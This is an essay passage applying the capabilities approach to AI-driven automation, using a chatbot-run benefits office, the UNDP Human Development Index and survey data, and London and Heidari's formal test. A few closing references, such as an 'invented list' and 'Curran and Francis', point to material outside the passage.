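Suppose a benefits office with 100,000 claimants replaces its clerks with a text chatbot. The entitlement rules stay the same, and the average waiting time falls. But 8,000 claimants read poorly, and clerks used to help them fill in the forms. Without that help, 5,000 of these claimants can't complete a claim worth $3,000 a year.

Each of the other 95,000 claimants saves ten hours of queuing a year, which an economist would count as $19 million in total at $20 an hour. The office saves another $6 million in wages. The $15 million in lost benefits cancels out because the government keeps the money, so the net gain is $25 million. It becomes a loss only if the economist gives a dollar lost by the 5,000 more than about 2.67 times the weight of a dollar gained by anyone else. The waiting-time figures look good partly because the average excludes people who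 give up.

A fairness researcher would find a huge gap between good and poor readers, but only if the office recorded who reads well. If the 5,000 are spread evenly across sexes and ethnic groups, a standard audit would find nothing. A lawyer who checked the rules would also find nothing, because the office has refused nobody. But the UN committee on economic and social rights says social security must be accessible in practice, so once someone notices the problem, a lawyer could argue that the state has breached a duty under human-rights law.

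An assessor using a capability measure asks from the start whether each claimant can get the money with the skills and help she has. This identifies the 5,000 who can't and the reason, which also suggests remedies. If one clerk can help 250 people a year and costs $60,000, then 20 clerks could help all of them for $1.2 million, and the office would keep most of its savings. A chatbot that speaks might work better than the old paper forms. The approach therefore gives no reason to oppose automation as such.

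Indiana began replacing local caseworkers with call centres and online forms in 2006. Virginia Eubanks reports in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the state denied more than a million applications for benefits in three years, 54% more than in the three years before. The recession may explain part of the increase, because more people applied.

### A formal test for AI systems

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the approach into a test of whether an AI system benefits a person. They write what she achieves as

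*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*),

where *x* is her resources, including information and any AI system she can use, *s* is the society she lives in, *c* is her own characteristics, such as eyesight or literacy, and *f* is the way she uses what she has. The result, *b*, is a list of functionings. Her freedom is the set of all the lists she could achieve. Her "real freedom" is the part of that set in which she reaches the threshold for every basic capability.

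London and Heidari also pick out her best available lives, using her own considered goals. A life belongs to this group if no available alternative is at least as good for all her goals and better for one. She can therefore value her career and her family without putting them on a single scale. What anyone does to her, with or without AI, is permissible only if

- her real freedom still contains at least one option;
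- for each of her best lives, she still has an option at least as good for every goal.

Suppose Omar, one of the 5,000, could pay a neighbour to deal with the chatbot but would then have no money for medicine. If he doesn't pay, he loses his benefit and can't buy enough food. He can reach either threshold but not both, so his real freedom is empty and the office has failed the first condition, however much time it saves other people. If he was already below a threshold when the clerks left, London and Heidari require the office at least not to reduce his access to basic capabilities further.

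The first condition also gives some protection against adaptive preferences. Omar may have stopped hoping for anything beyond food and medicine, which would leave fewer goals for the second condition to protect, but the thresholds in the first condition don't depend on what he hopes for.

London and Heidari separate weak benefits from meaningful ones in the same way. A speaker that plays music on command gives most people a new option that hardly matters to them. Software that helps a shop owner build a website may advance one of her main goals, and a system that finds earthquake victims under rubble protects a basic capability.

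London and Heidari also use the model to distinguish wrongs that people often group as bias or unfairness. Suppose a son wants to monitor his mother's home because he cares most about her safety, while she cares more about privacy. If he installs the system anyway, he commits unjustified paternalism. If he threatens to stop helping her unless she accepts it, he coerces her, and if he hides how much it records, he deceives her. If he installs it to sell the recordings, he exploits her. London and Heidari allow paternalism in rare cases, such as when software blocks scam calls because the owner asked for this in advance.

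The second condition is too strict as it stands. A journalist may have no equally good option left if a rival gets the only job that would have fulfilled her ambitions, but neither the rival nor the employer has done anything wrong. The condition would also let a translator who lost work she loved to AI veto its use, even if the same AI gave millions of people access to medical advice in their own language. London and Heidari leave open how to weigh different people's interests against each other, which they regard as a question of justice, so their model can identify a harm to one person but can't rank harms to different people.

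### The approach at the United Nations

UNDP has used the approach since 1990 in its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025) applies the approach to AI. It describes the aim of development as lives that people "value and have reason to value", and examines which choices would make AI serve that aim. UNDP favours AI that adds to what people can do over AI that merely replaces them.

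For the report, UNDP commissioned the *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), which covered 21,214 people in 21 countries that contain 63% of the world's population. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, by phone except in Germany and the United States, where people answered online. On average across education, health and work, about a fifth of respondents had used AI in the past month. About two-thirds of those in countries with a low, medium or high HDI expected to use it within a year, compared with 46% in countries with a very high HDI.

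Part of the expected increase may come from the wording. The question about the past month asked about "health care services or applications", while the one about the coming year asked about using AI for medical advice. Use is also a poor guide to capability, because someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain may have an additional source of advice or may no longer have access to a doctor. The answers about control over one's life are a better guide. Older people were more likely than younger people to expect AI to reduce their control. But a phone survey misses people without phones, and UNDP notes that very poor people with little education lack internet access, so the people most like Omar are the hardest to study.

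The HDI would not detect his problem either. It uses national averages, and unclaimed benefits leave average income unchanged.

### Weights bring back the trade-offs

Combining capabilities into one number also sets how much of one makes up for a loss of another. The HDI is the geometric mean of three scores. The score for life expectancy rises in a straight line from 20 to 85 years, and the score for income rises with the logarithm of income per head above $100. In a country with an average income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, an extra year of life therefore raises the index as much as $59 more income per head. In a country with an income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 80, it raises the index as much as $6,750 more. The economist Martin Ravallion has criticised the index for trade-offs like these. The value of a statistical life is similarly higher in rich countries than in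 poor ones.

Nussbaum refuses to trade one capability threshold against another. When a government can't afford both clerks for Omar and a clinic for someone else, she calls the choice tragic because either option wrongs someone. She may be right, but the government still has to decide which to fund first.

Sen replies that people can often rank options without agreeing on exact weights. The scores below are invented.

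| Harm | Loss of health | Loss of control over home life |
|---|---|---|
| Software cuts home-care visits | 4 | 3 |
| A landlord's software monitors tenants | 1 | 5 |
| A diet app gives bad advice | 2 | 1 |

The care cuts are worse than the diet app whatever the weights. They are also worse than the monitoring if health gets more than 40% of the weight, and the monitoring is worse than the diet app if health gets less than 80%. Two people who give health 45% and 75% of the weight will therefore rank all three cases the same way. But they may disagree about closer cases, and this method still adds up losses across people.

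Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, also defends a plurality of values, though he doesn't build on Sen or Nussbaum. He criticises the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies human preferences overall, a view he finds in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Preferences may be racist, misinformed or adapted to oppression. On this view, if enough Romans enjoyed watching lions eat Christians, their enjoyment would outweigh the victims' wish to live. Some economists would count only informed and unprejudiced preferences. Tasioulas is aware of such revisions but still regards the theory as highly contestable.

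He thinks some values can't be measured against each other, so there may be several acceptable choices and no best one. He also cares about procedures and participation as well as outcomes. A patient may not mind whether a person or a machine diagnoses her cancer, as long as the diagnosis is right, but a defendant loses something if a machine sentences him, even if it is less biased than a judge. By the same reasoning, even if a talking chatbot pays Omar correctly, he could have a complaint if nobody accountable will ever hear his appeal, and a capability measure could easily miss it.

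### How much disagreement remains?

Any list of capabilities needs a justification. Nussbaum believes that people with very different religions and philosophies could accept hers, but it is hard to know whether they would. Sen would choose capabilities through public discussion, which is circular because people who can't read will struggle to take part in a debate about whether literacy matters. London and Heidari have a better justification. They argue that everyone needs certain basic capabilities to form, pursue and revise a plan of life. This clearly supports including health and literacy, but the case for play or contact with other species is weaker.

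Capabilities are also hard to measure because they include options that people don't take. The office can't tell from its records whether someone who never claimed a benefit was unable to claim it or didn't want it. It could estimate how many were unable to by offering a clerk's help to a random sample of people who haven't claimed. If 60 out of 100 people offered help then claim, compared with 10 out of 100 who aren't offered it, lack of help was stopping about half of them.

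People can be wronged without losing any capability, which is a harder problem for using capabilities to join rights and welfare. If a stranger naps in your bed without permission, or a company copies your photograph and never uses it, you can still do everything you could do before. Sen accepts that capabilities don't cover fair treatment. Women tend to live longer than men when both get the same care, but he thinks it would be wrong to give women worse care to equalize lifespans. A lawyer therefore still needs rights that don't depend on capabilities.

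The approach covers the deaths in item (d) of the invented list, because a dead person has no capabilities. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue in *Disadvantage* (2007) that people also need to be secure in what they can do, which would make the risk itself a harm. But their argument doesn't settle how a 1 in 1,000 risk to everyone compares with 50,000 wrongful rejections. Curran and Francis could therefore both accept the approach and still disagree about small risks.

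Capability thresholds work fairly well for people who will exist, since a person can fall below one even if she owes her existence to the policy that put her there. But they give no reason to regret that someone was never born. A longtermist who counts a trillion possible lives therefore needs a separate principle, which a lawyer who thinks nobody can wrong a merely possible person has to reject. For living people like Omar, the capabilities approach gives economists, fairness researchers and lawyers the same evidence of who has lost what, but they still need their own principles to decide whose loss takes priority.
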